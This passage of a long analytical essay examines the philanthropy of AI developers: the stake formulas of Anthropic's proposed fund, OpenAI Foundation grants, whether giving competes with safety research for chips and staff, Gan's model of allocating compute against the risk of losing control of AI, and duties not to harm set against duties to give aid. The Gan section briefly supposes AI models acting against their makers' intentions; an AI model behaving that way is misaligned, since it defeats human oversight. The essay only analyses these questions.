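The phrase "every 50% increase" can mean two things. If each step is half of the baseline, a company with a $1 trillion baseline reaches steps at $1.5 trillion, $2 trillion, $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion. When its value has tripled, it has reached four steps, and the fund holds 5% plus four times 2%, or 13%. If each step is instead 50% more than the last, the steps come at $1.5 trillion, $2.25 trillion and about $3.4 trillion. The company has reached only two of them when its value triples, so the fund holds 9%.

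The fund's percentage is 5 + 2*n*, where *n* is the number of steps passed. If a company is worth *r* times its baseline, then on the first reading, where each step adds half the baseline value, *n* is (*r* − 1) ÷ 0.5, rounded down. On the compounding reading, where each step multiplies the value by 1.5, *n* is the largest whole number for which 1.5 to the power *n* is no more than *r*.

| Value as a multiple of the baseline | Stake if the steps are equal | Stake if the steps compound |
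|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 7% |
| 3 | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 15% |

These figures assume that the board approves every addition, that the fund never sells or gives away a share, and that Anthropic issues no other shares that dilute it.

With a $1 trillion baseline, the readings would differ by four percentage points at $3 trillion, or $120 billion, which is more than the founders' whole pledge was worth at the offer price. The equal-step reading also becomes impossible if the company grows enough, because at 25 times the baseline the fund would be due 101% of the shares. So Anthropic probably means the steps to compound, or will set a ceiling, or expects the board to use its discretion well before then.

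The baseline matters just as much. If the board chose $2 trillion, roughly the company's value on its first day of trading, Anthropic would have to reach $3 trillion before the fund could receive anything extra. With a baseline of $1 trillion, the first day's price would already have passed at least one step, and the fund could have received more shares because of a price that lasted less than a week. Using an average price over several months would be safer for both the charities and the shareholders than using a single day's price.

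Since October, Anthropic has sold shares to the public and published the public benefit report it promised. The company also promised more information on the fund's governance and growth thresholds "in coming months". It is unclear whether stockholders have voted on the initial 5%. The fund is a proposal and doesn't count as money given until they approve it and Anthropic transfers the shares.

### Founders, employees and company programmes

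Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as meant for public purposes. The fund accounts for 5% of the company's shares and the founders' pledge for about 8%, which leaves about 7% for the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares. This last promise, the least discussed of the three, may therefore be larger than the fund, and it would be worth about $70 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion. Anthropic's total does not show how much of the 7% comes from employees and how much from the company.

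Nearly all of this money is still in shares, most of which employees cannot yet sell or donate. Once they can, employees who give shares to an intermediary charity may take years to choose the final recipients.

Anthropic's cash programmes are much smaller but more definite. The initial $150 million for Claude Corps comes to $150,000 per placement, which presumably covers training and administration as well as pay. The company has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the economy, though it conceded in announcing the fund that "bolder approaches may be needed".

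If the two programmes don't overlap, they total $350 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic will probably spread this spending over a longer period, so the annual share should be lower. Some of the $200 million will pay for research, which helps displaced workers only if somebody acts on the findings.

Google, Microsoft and Meta are hard to compare with these two. They were rich before the AI boom, and their giving covers causes that have little to do with AI. A total for any of them would mix new gifts with old ones, and could include donated software valued at a list price far above what it costs the company to provide. Microsoft's contribution to RAISE US clearly funds work on AI's effects, but a single gift is weak evidence of the company's priorities.

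### How much reaches poor countries

Very little of the money that can be traced goes to people in poor countries. *Committing to communities* restricts the OpenAI Foundation's community grants to organisations that are based in the United States and work mainly there. The hepatitis C project will start in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Together, the community grants and the hepatitis C project account for about $160 million of the $515 million in the table of grants. Claude Corps is also for American nonprofits.

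The clearest exception is a $50 million partnership that the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced to help cities around the world improve public services with AI. If the OpenAI Foundation pays half and all of that money goes to cities in poor countries, they would receive $25 million from it, or 2.5% of the $1 billion it has reportedly approved. Richer cities can presumably apply too, so the figure may be lower.

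The Foundation's website also lists projects on weather or crop forecasting for smallholder farmers and on voice technology, without amounts. Makanju writes that her team is talking to organisations in agriculture and humanitarian response. These could become substantial programmes. For now, poor countries are getting a few per cent of the approved grants, unless the half missing from the table looks very different from the half in it.

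Medical research might help them later. An Alzheimer's drug or a cheaper way to test new molecules would eventually benefit patients everywhere, and open data costs a scientist in Nairobi no more than one in Boston. But the personalised cancer vaccines that the Foundation supports at the University of North Carolina require a laboratory to sequence each patient's tumour, so hospitals in rich countries will have them first, probably by many years.

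Anthropic's fund could quickly change how much AI developers give away and to whom. It may make "direct distributions to specific populations", which could mean cash for very poor families, although the company's main example is workers who lose out to AI. One per cent of a $50 billion stake would be $500 million, about as much as all the OpenAI Foundation grants in the table. Anthropic has not named a population or a budget.

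### How much goes to safety work outside the companies

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, and at least a quarter of it went to outside safety work. Observer reported that it gave $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

In 2025 the share fell to almost nothing. The Foundation granted about $41 million that year and announced $40.5 million in awards to community groups in December. If it recorded those awards in the same year, about half a million dollars remained for all other purposes. OpenAI may have paid for outside safety research directly from the company, and the nonprofit's accounts would not include that spending.

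The resilience programme should reverse this. Taylor says its model safety strand will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting dangerous behaviour. Zaremba argues that although AI companies already invest heavily in safety, society also needs outside institutions to evaluate models and check that companies deploy them safely. Groups funded by such grants would have an independence that a larger internal team would not.

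Model safety shares the initial $130 million with three other areas, and the Foundation has not said how it will divide the money. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, which is 3% of the billion dollars in approved grants and less than a third of what the hepatitis C project receives. At the rough rate of $14 million a week estimated earlier, that would pay for a little over two weeks of Anthropic's safety compute, and the entire $130 million would pay for about nine weeks.

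Anthropic has not set aside any part of its proposed fund for outside safety research. The fund could support such research, since an independent evaluator earns Anthropic no money and would fit the fund's purpose. Anthropic's founders and employees could also give their own shares to safety groups. Their choices may matter more than the fund's, because they have promised about three times as much of the company.

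## Whether safety research and giving compete for the same resources

Giving money away takes resources from safety research only if the developer could have turned the gift into something its safety researchers can use, and would have done so. People who want a developer to put safety first often treat each dollar given away as a dollar taken from safety research. But if Anthropic cancelled a $1 billion donation and spent the money on advertising, the charity would lose $1 billion without any benefit to safety.

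### Turning shares into cash

Anthropic and its founders have mostly promised shares, and the company can sell shares for cash. Alongside its public offering, it arranged to sell $26 billion of stock privately to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These partners also supply chips or data centres, so some of the money will go back to them. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud business alone is about $121.3 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

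Giving away shares has little effect on a company's ability to raise money. Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $1,000 each and gives a charitable fund enough new shares to own 5% of the company. The business is worth the same as before, so each share falls to about $950. To raise $10 billion for safety research, the company must now sell about 10.5 million shares instead of 10 million. It can still raise the full amount, and its existing shareholders bear the cost of the gift. The gift would reduce the safety budget only if investors refused to buy more shares or the company refused to issue them.

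The gift would not reduce the founders' control over the company either. thezvi notes that the Public Benefit Fund's shares will carry no votes. The founders' single special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

A company's accounts can overstate how much money its giving takes from research. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, and Rijo reports that the company's programme for matching employees' donations added $2.0 billion to its costs. Without that charge, Anthropic would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But the charge was non-cash, so it did not reduce the money the company had for chips and salaries.

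Donations from the founders' own shares compete even less with the company's safety budget. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), each of the seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep more than $18 billion. That is less than 2% of each founder's holdings, and the company receives nothing from the sales. A founder who decides against buying bed nets keeps the money, unless they give it to an outside safety group, in which case two charities are competing for the same donation.

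### Buying chips when chips are scarce

Cash is harder to turn into computing power than the size of Anthropic's contracts suggests. Developers must book much of their capacity years before they know how much their customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Tom's Hardware puts the usual lead time at 12 to 18 months. A signed contract doesn't guarantee capacity, because some suppliers depend on borrowed money to build. Anthropic warned investors that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

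Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter renting chips at short notice. It told investors that such compute costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under long contracts, but didn't publish the premium. If the premium were 50%, $1 billion of short-term rental would buy as much computing as $667 million under a long contract. Some of the chips might otherwise have gone to other researchers, including safety researchers at universities, who can't outbid a company of Anthropic's size.

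A developer that cancels a donation to buy compute for safety research can pay the normal price and get the chips next year, or get fewer chips now for the same money. It could instead move chips it already controls from other teams to its safety team, which takes no extra cash.

Turning chips back into cash is harder still. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, so pausing a training run would leave it with idle chips but no extra money to donate. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which either side can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. Otherwise, the quickest way to raise money from spare chips is to use them to sell more access to Claude. Anthropic could probably do that at once, because customers want more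 than it can supply.

### Hiring from a small pool

Spending more can attract safety researchers to a company, but it can't quickly increase the total number of them. Celia Ford writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of Hashim's newsletter, that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in philosophy, political science or economics. She argues that every expert a company hires is one lost to nonprofit and public research. If Anthropic cancelled a donation and used the money to hire a university's best interpretability researcher, its safety team would grow by one, but the world would have the same number of safety researchers. The researcher might get more done with better access and more chips, but the money would have bought only that increase in output.

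Charities that deliver health care or cash mostly hire different people than AI safety teams do. A logistics manager who gets bed nets to villages in Malawi probably wasn't choosing between that job and one studying deceptive models, so a gift to such a charity is unlikely to take staff from safety research. Grants for AI tools, however, may pay for the same engineers that safety teams need.

The shortage is probably not absolute. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to roughly 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Many of the more than 3,000 people it added presumably work in sales, operations or product engineering, but a company that can absorb that many could surely absorb some more safety researchers.

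AI is also changing how much a shortage of staff limits safety research. The same article reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. If AI agents can run the routine parts of a safety experiment, a team short of engineers can use more compute instead. It would still need people who can choose good questions and notice when an agent's answer is wrong, and they may be the hardest to find.

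### The price of one percentage point

Anthropic's prospectus puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, so shifting 1% of that spending would move about $90 million. The bill rose to about $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Financial Express reports an increase over nine months of $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a similar third-quarter figure of about $9.8 billion.

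At that rate, one point costs about $100 million a quarter, or $400 million a year. Half of the third-quarter bill went to more expensive short-term chips, so the amount of computing a point buys has risen less than its price. The table compares the cost of a point with what developers and the OpenAI Foundation have given or planned to give.

| Giving | Amount | Equivalent in points of Anthropic's compute for a year |
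|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.1 |
| Claude Corps and Anthropic's economic programme | $350 million, probably over several years | 0.9 |
| OpenAI Foundation's plan for the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion | 2.5 |

The comparison mixes two organisations because OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but it still gives a rough sense of scale. Anthropic could match the full cost of its two main cash programmes by moving less than one percentage point of its compute for a year. Its chip use might vary by well over a percentage point from one month to the next.

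This is one percentage point of all Anthropic's compute, including the part that serves customers. Anthropic's estimate that 6% goes to safety is a share of research compute alone, and one percentage point of that cost about $59 million in the first half of the year.

Anthropic also forgoes sales when it uses chips for safety, and the prospectus allows a rough estimate of how much. In the first half of 2026, the company earned $16.29 billion in revenue from $2.38 billion of compute for paying customers, or nearly $7 for each dollar of compute. Moving one percentage point of compute from safety to customers would have brought in about $610 million more in those six months, if the extra use had sold at the same average rate. The true figure would be lower, since the last customers to get capacity probably pay less than the average and the company pays commissions to the partners who resell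 Claude. But it could easily exceed the $90 million that the chips cost.

### What only the developer can do

The best argument for putting a developer's resources into safety is that others can't do the same work. Only the developer has its unreleased models, its training data and the staff who built them, whereas anyone can fund malaria nets. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, each party should do the work it is better at relative to its alternatives, even if it could do everything.

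Suppose an AI developer and a foundation each have $100 million. Each could buy the same number of malaria bed nets. But if they spent the money on safety research, the developer would get ten useful results and the foundation only four, because outside researchers can't study the newest models. If each splits its money evenly between nets and research, together they buy $100 million of nets and get seven results. If the developer funds only research and the foundation buys only nets, they buy the same number of nets and get ten results.

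The example works because the foundation buys the nets. In practice, a developer can't make other donors buy them, and if nobody does, some children will go without nets because the developer specialised. The argument also concerns chips, access and staff rather than money in general. Money from selling Anthropic shares is no more useful for funding safety research than any other billionaire's money, except that Anthropic's staff may know which research to fund. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason for a developer's researchers to work on safety, but a weak reason for its founders not to buy nets.

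Some of the advantage also comes from the developer's own choices. If a company keeps its models secret, researchers can study them only at that company. If it gave outside researchers secure access, the foundation in the example might get eight results instead of four, and the case for spending everything in-house would be weaker. Security limits how much access a company can give, since wider access to an unreleased model makes it easier to steal or misuse.

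#### Whether safety teams can use more money

A safety team might already have all the money it can spend well. New researchers need experienced people to supervise them, and a team that doubles in a year could spend most of its time on interviews and training. When a team can't use more money well, the developer can give away an extra $100 million with very little loss to safety.

This objection is plausible, but developers don't routinely publish the figures needed to test it, such as how long safety experiments wait for chips or how many posts stay empty for lack of good candidates. The answer may also differ by resource, since a team with a backlog of experiments can use more chips right away even if it couldn't find ten good people to hire this year.

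A limit on how much money a safety team can use today doesn't justify permanently giving up on funding it. The developer could pay for doctoral students who will be ready in four years, build tools that let each researcher supervise more work, or hold the money until the team grows. Charities also have limits on how much they can use at once, as the gap between the OpenAI Foundation's approvals and payments suggests. Bed nets are unusual because a donor can quickly spend a great deal on something that already works.

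#### Whether outsiders do better research

Outside researchers may know less about a model but be freer to criticise it. In Hashim's newsletter, Ford argues that some subjects will stay off limits for experts who join AI companies, and that experts who spend their days with the leaders they should be criticising may come to share their views. Her examples are mostly economists and philosophers, including Chad Jones, who has written on how much society should spend to reduce the risk from AI. The worry seems just as strong for technical work, because a researcher whose shares would lose value if a model failed its safety tests has a reason to find that it passed.

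Ford acknowledges that academics have bad incentives too, and that staff at the leading AI companies have been surprisingly open so far, including about their employers' faults. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argues that nobody can see the frontier of AI development without working inside one of these companies. He has a point about some kinds of work, since an outsider can't fix a flaw in a training process that the company won't describe. But independence matters more than closeness for checking whether a company's safety claims are true, provided that the checker can test the real model. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund independent testing through its resilience programme, so some of its giving will also be spent on safety.

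### How Anthropic separates the two

Anthropic keeps safety research in the business because that research has commercial as well as public value, and reserves its new fund for other public purposes. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, according to Business Today.

This arrangement protects safety research from one kind of competition with philanthropy. If a single "public benefit" budget funded both, a manager might cut an interpretability project to pay for a jobs programme. Anthropic's plan removes that incentive by funding the two from different sources.

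But when safety research is part of the business, it competes for chips and engineers with the next model and with paying customers. Anthropic can justify a test that makes Claude more reliable because it helps sales, but a test that might show that Claude shouldn't be sold at all has less commercial value, at least in the short run. Anthropic's commercial reason for funding safety research therefore supports the second test less well, although it may be the more important of the two.

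### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

The contest inside the business is the subject of Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a single AI company whose computing power doubles every six months. (He used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says that he checked its output.) The company divides its compute among three uses:

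*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

Here *x* is the share that goes to capability research, *s* the share for safety research, and *i* the share that serves customers. Gan assumes shares of 50%, 5% and 45% in the baseline, which he calls full speed. Since the shares must add up to one, the company can raise *s* only by lowering *x* or *i*. There is no term for charity. Giving food banks free access to Claude would count as part of *i*, and donating company stock would not appear.

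The model covers a period in which AI progresses from automating the work of programmers to outperforming top human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. In each month there is some chance that people permanently lose control of AI, which Gan calls the hazard:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

The term *h* is the risk from each month that a model of a given ability is in use, because the model has repeated chances to act against its makers' intentions. The term *k* is the risk from each step up in ability, since training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion. The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

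Safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. Gan assumes that half of what the company learns about safety at the baseline needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Capability research has diminishing returns too, so halving its share of compute slows progress to about 71% of its former speed at any given level of ability and lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.1. The delay lowers risk by giving safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability, but raises it by adding months of exposure to *h*. At the baseline, the first effect is larger. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing down would by itself increase the risk.

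#### Which source costs less

Gan then asks how a regulator should find compute for safety. The regulator wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers must not lose more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise get during the period, and no advance in ability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research preserves their service for now, but they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the period ends. Gan measures both losses in units of lost service, so the rule is to take compute from wherever doing so reduces hazard most per unit lost.

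Whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research depends on how much compute customers will get after the period ends. In the baseline, the threshold is 63.5% of the total. If customers will get more than that, finishing late would hurt them a lot, so taking compute from them now does less harm. If they will get less, a delay would hurt them little, and it is better to take the compute from capability research.

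| | Customers get 95% afterwards | Customers stay at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed per unit of service lost, taking from customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Hazard removed per unit of service lost, taking from capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Cheaper source | Customers | Capability research |

It is unclear whether a company could switch its research chips to serving customers so easily. Anthropic describes its compute as one interchangeable pool, which supports the left-hand column, but it also warns investors that leased equipment may suit its needs poorly, as the right-hand column assumes.

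The dividing line depends heavily on the assumptions. It passes 95%, so that the compute should come from capability research in either case, if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute or if the regulator lets customers lose about 30% of their services instead of 11.5%. The second change has this effect because each further chip matters more to customers who have already given up most of theirs. The line is even more sensitive to how services are valued. Gan assumes that their value rises with the square root of the quantity. With a fourth root, the line is at 240%, so the compute should always come from capability research. With a power of three-quarters, it falls to 43%, so the compute should come from customers in both columns of the table.

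#### From 75% to 51%

In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if safety research gets no extra compute. If the regulator takes compute only from customers and sets shares that stay constant, safety research's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, customers' share falls to 35.2%, and the probability of catastrophe drops to about 58%.

Spending the same budget early works better. In Gan's best version, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the probability to 51%. Early safety work takes less away from customers because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage, and what the company learns protects it for the rest of the period. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point at this budget.

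Gan also runs a scenario that starts at 25%, where the same approach lowers the probability to 14%. The total hazard roughly halves in both scenarios. He scaled his assumption about how well safety research works to fit each starting point, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another judgement from that example, which he interprets to mean that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%. Nobody has measured *h*, *k* or *S* for a real model. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. When Gan lets the danger continue, a version of the policy with constant shares leaves the probability at 99.25%.

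The model accounts for rivals only through its 12-month limit on delay, so it leaves out the pressures that race models describe. Its main results also treat safety and capability research as separate. But some safety work, such as the honesty training discussed earlier, also makes AI models more capable. In the variants Gan tested with this overlap, a fixed rule performed 7 to 11 percentage points worse than one that took it into account.

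Despite these doubts, Gan's method of comparing what a company gives up still holds. A company loses sales if it takes compute from customers and delays its research if it takes compute from there, and Gan shows what somebody would need to know to choose between them. For Anthropic, he chooses to take it from capability research. At least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, which is above his 64% threshold. His conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because that 73% includes free users and the staff's own use of Claude, so the true research share could be below the threshold.

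### When capability research is the main rival

Giving takes from safety research when both need the same scarce resource, such as computing power. On the earlier estimates, free access to Claude may have used nearly twice as much compute as safety research in the first half of 2026. Most free users are potential customers rather than recipients of charity, but a large donation of Claude to hospitals would also use chips that safety researchers could use. Lending a charity fifty engineers who could otherwise test models would take staff time from safety research.

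A foundation with a fixed grant budget faces the trade-off most directly. When the OpenAI Foundation decides how to spend its next $100 million, any money it gives to a hepatitis programme can't also go to an outside safety laboratory. A small developer that is short of cash and can't sell shares faces much the same trade-off.

Anthropic is not short of cash for now. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale, according to thezvi. Its commitments for the year to September 2027 come to about $71 billion. That could change, because its commitments due by 2030 total more than $450 billion, according to Business Today.

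Suppose Anthropic did give away $1 billion in cash and bought $1 billion less compute as a result. Safety accounted for about 4% of the compute bill in the earlier estimate. If the company spread the cut evenly, safety would lose about $40 million, and capability research and customers would lose nearly all the rest. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety for a year would give safety $400 million, ten times as much. Safety would lose the full $1 billion only if managers took all of it from the safety budget, which they would not have to do.

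For a company that has plenty of money, can sell shares and has fewer chips than it wants, capability research is therefore the main competitor to safety research. Both use the same chips and often the same people, and capability research has strong support inside the company. Gan points out that Anthropic keeps chips in research while customers are asking for more, which suggests that it values research compute above the revenue the chips could earn. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more and more of its research, and that the company won't slow down unilaterally.

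Anthropic has sometimes put safety ahead of capability. The Indian Express reports that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay can free chips and engineers for safety work within days, whereas cancelling a donation would free cash that the company would still have to use to obtain chips and hire researchers.

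## Whether developers owe safety before they owe charity

A rich developer can move chips from capability research to safety without cancelling any of its gifts. It might still owe one before the other. A factory owner who is poisoning a river should stop before he endows a library, however good the library, and many people who want AI developers to put safety first reason in much the same way:

1. Developers impose a risk of serious harm on people who have not agreed to it.
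2. Duties not to harm others or impose undue risk on them (negative duties) are stricter than the duty to help people whether or not one caused their need (the duty of beneficence).
3. Safety research reduces the risk.
4. When the same resources could serve either duty, a developer should meet the stricter one first.

It follows that a developer should reduce the risk from its own systems before it gives money away.

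Developers admit much of the first premise. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that there is "no assurance" its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks will succeed, according to the L.A. Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Investors who read that and bought shares have arguably accepted the risk, but a farmer in Malawi has not. The third premise, that the research makes people safer, often goes unstated, but a developer has no duty to fund research that doesn't.

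### Why not harming might come first

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, sorted duties by what gives rise to them. Some come from promises, some from wrongs we have done, some from services others have done for us, and some simply from our ability to make someone's life better. He listed the duty not to injure people separately from the duty to help them, and thought the first more stringent, so we should not, for example, steal from one person to give alms to another.

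Ross did not think negative duties always take priority. He called all of these duties "prima facie", meaning that each counts in favour of an act but a weightier one can outweigh it. A man may break a trivial promise in order to help the victims of an accident. Ross offered no formula for such conflicts and thought we can only study the case and form an opinion.

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) uses pairs of cases to explain why the number of deaths doesn't settle what we should do. The driver of a runaway tram will kill five people unless he steers onto a track where he will kill one. He should steer, because he will injure somebody either way and should injure as few as possible. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The numbers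 are the same and nobody wants the death in either case, yet Foot thought the hospital's case was different because the hospital would be injuring one person in order to aid others.

A developer that defends a dangerous model by pointing to the medicines it will help discover resembles the hospital. But unlike the fumes, the model is not certain to kill, and Foot left open what we should do when a great many people are involved.

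Choosing between two budget items is also different from gassing a patient, so suppose the hospital could vent the fumes outdoors for $10,000. Instead, it makes the gas without the vent and gives the $10,000 to a clinic. The clinic may save more people than the vent would have. The sixth patient still has the stronger complaint, because the hospital kills him, whereas if it had bought the vent, it would only have failed to help the clinic's patients.

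A weight, *w*, can express how much stronger the duty to avoid causing deaths is than the duty to prevent other deaths. Preventing one death a developer would otherwise cause then counts as much as preventing *w* deaths from other causes. If a dollar of safety research prevents *s* deaths and a dollar of aid prevents *a*, safety comes first when *w* × *s* is greater than *a*. With a weight of 10, safety research comes first if it prevents a fifth as many deaths per dollar as aid does, but not if it prevents a fiftieth as many. Ross would have disliked this arithmetic, but anyone who agrees with him that a great enough good can override a stricter duty needs some idea of how well the research works.

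The argument also covers fewer people than its supporters may expect. Broome (2024), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, holds that we owe duties of justice to particular people, who have a right to what we owe them. He imagines Sarah, who lives 150 years from now and whose life is not very good because we let climate change go unchecked. If we had acted differently, different couples would have met and had children, and Sarah would probably not exist, so it is hard to see how we have wronged her.

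If AI killed everyone, future generations would have even less of a claim, because they would never exist. Many advocates of safety research rest much of their case on those generations. On Broome's account, that part of the case is about doing good rather than avoiding injustice, so it has no automatic priority over donating bed nets. People alive today still have a right not to be endangered by developers.

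### Safety as a business cost

On this view, safety research is an obligation, not a form of charity. A chemical company doesn't count the filter on its chimney as a donation, and a developer should likewise subtract the cost of making its systems acceptably safe before it works out how much it can give. Even if the law lets the developer spend that money on something else, doing so would be morally wrong.

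The OpenAI Foundation plans to pay for independent testing of AI models through its resilience programme. If OpenAI has a duty to the public to test its own models, a charity that pays for those tests is covering the company's expense. The tests should be independent, but OpenAI could fund them and let someone else choose the testers.

Promises complicate the ranking of safety above charity, because developers have made promises about both. Ross thought that, other things equal, we should keep our word and pay our debts before we give to charity. OpenAI once pledged a fifth of its secured compute to safety, and Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. A founder who kept the shares would be breaking a promise, even if the law allowed it, so this giving is no longer purely a matter of beneficence.

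### When a model is safe enough

Drivers are not expected to eliminate every risk they pose to others. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, starts from the small risks that people impose on others when they drive to work or use an electrical appliance. A motorist who has checked her brakes and keeps to the speed limit may give her savings to famine relief instead of buying a safer car. A developer might similarly reach a level of safety that meets its negative duty, and beneficence should then guide how it spends the rest of its money.

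American lawyers have a rule of thumb for finding such a level, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A person should take a precaution if its cost is less than the expected harm it prevents:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss if the accident happens, and *P* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of it. Suppose a test costs $100 million and the accident would cost $1 trillion. If the test lowers the chance of the accident by one in 1,000, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm, and the developer should run it. If it lowers the chance by one in 20,000, it prevents only $50 million, and the developer may spend the money elsewhere.

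The rule works badly when a catastrophe could kill everyone. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss, *L*, is $80 quadrillion, and the developer should run the same $100 million test even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one in 800 million. The rule would nearly always require another precaution, so the developer might never get to charity.

A developer's safety duty is to limit risk, and spending money is only one way to do that. Once its safety team can't use any more money, a bigger budget won't reduce the risk further. If the remaining risk is still too high, the developer should delay the model or restrict who can use it. That would cost it future revenue but leave its existing cash free to give away.

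So a developer can spend part of its money on the basis of beneficence even if its models are not yet safe enough. Showing that a developer has fully met its negative duty, the duty not to harm, is much harder. Anthropic's warning to investors gives no reason to think Anthropic has met it, and a developer would have to show this again for each more capable model.

### Whether aid is a strict duty too

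In his 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer wrote that if you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it, however far away the victim is. On this view, giving to the very poor is a duty, and a rich person who doesn't give does wrong. A founder with $18 billion of stock could give away nearly all of it without a comparable sacrifice.

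If Singer is right, "charity" is the wrong word for aid, but aid doesn't necessarily come before safety. Suppose the man by the pond has left his car rolling towards a crowded pavement, and he has time either to stop the car or to save the child. Most people would expect him to stop the car, partly because he set it moving. Foot thought that even the strictest duty to help weighs less than a duty not to harm, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children. Singer judges acts by their results, so he would ask only which choice prevents more harm. For him, the choice between safety research and aid would likewise depend on what the next dollar achieves.

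Gilabert (2005) argues in *The duty to eradicate global poverty* that the rich owe the poor assistance as a matter of justice, whether or not they caused the poverty. He thinks such duties are enforceable. If he is right, a government could tax a developer to pay for aid, even if the developer had already spent enough on safety.

Thomas Pogge reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that rich countries do cause poverty. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005), he argues that the present citizens of affluent countries, together with the ruling elites of most poor ones, are harming the global poor through the international rules they uphold. If he is right, aid is partial compensation for harm, and the second premise gives safety research no advantage over it.

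The weak step in Pogge's argument is the move from a country's conduct to that of a particular person or company. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objects that responsibility does not pass so easily from states to individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when governments wrote most of today's rules on trade and patents. Both companies have some influence over the rules now being written for AI, and if those rules predictably kept poor countries poor, Pogge's argument would apply to the companies more directly. For now, a developer is much more clearly responsible for its own models than for malaria.

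### Lost work and shared data

Some of what people call corporate generosity may be the payment of a debt. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may have a claim to compensation, and people whose writing trained the models may have a claim to a share of the proceeds. Ross would have put these claims under reparation, gratitude or justice. A developer should pay what it owes before it gives to charity.

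Inventors do not usually owe compensation to people who lose their jobs to a new technology. Car makers, for example, did not compensate blacksmiths. But Endörfer asks what we owe to people who foreseeably suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from activities that are risky but very good for society. He takes a contractualist approach, looking for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and argues that the answer depends on how contractualists treat risk.

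Suppose AI gives each of 100 workers a 90% chance of earning $20,000 more a year and a 10% chance of earning $60,000 less. Before anyone knows who will lose, each worker has an expected gain of $12,000, so an "ex ante" contractualist, who looks at people's prospects, may have little objection. An "ex post" contractualist looks at how things turn out and sees ten people who have each lost $60,000. The 90 winners have gained $1.8 million in total, so they could cover the losers' $600,000 in full and still keep $1.2 million.

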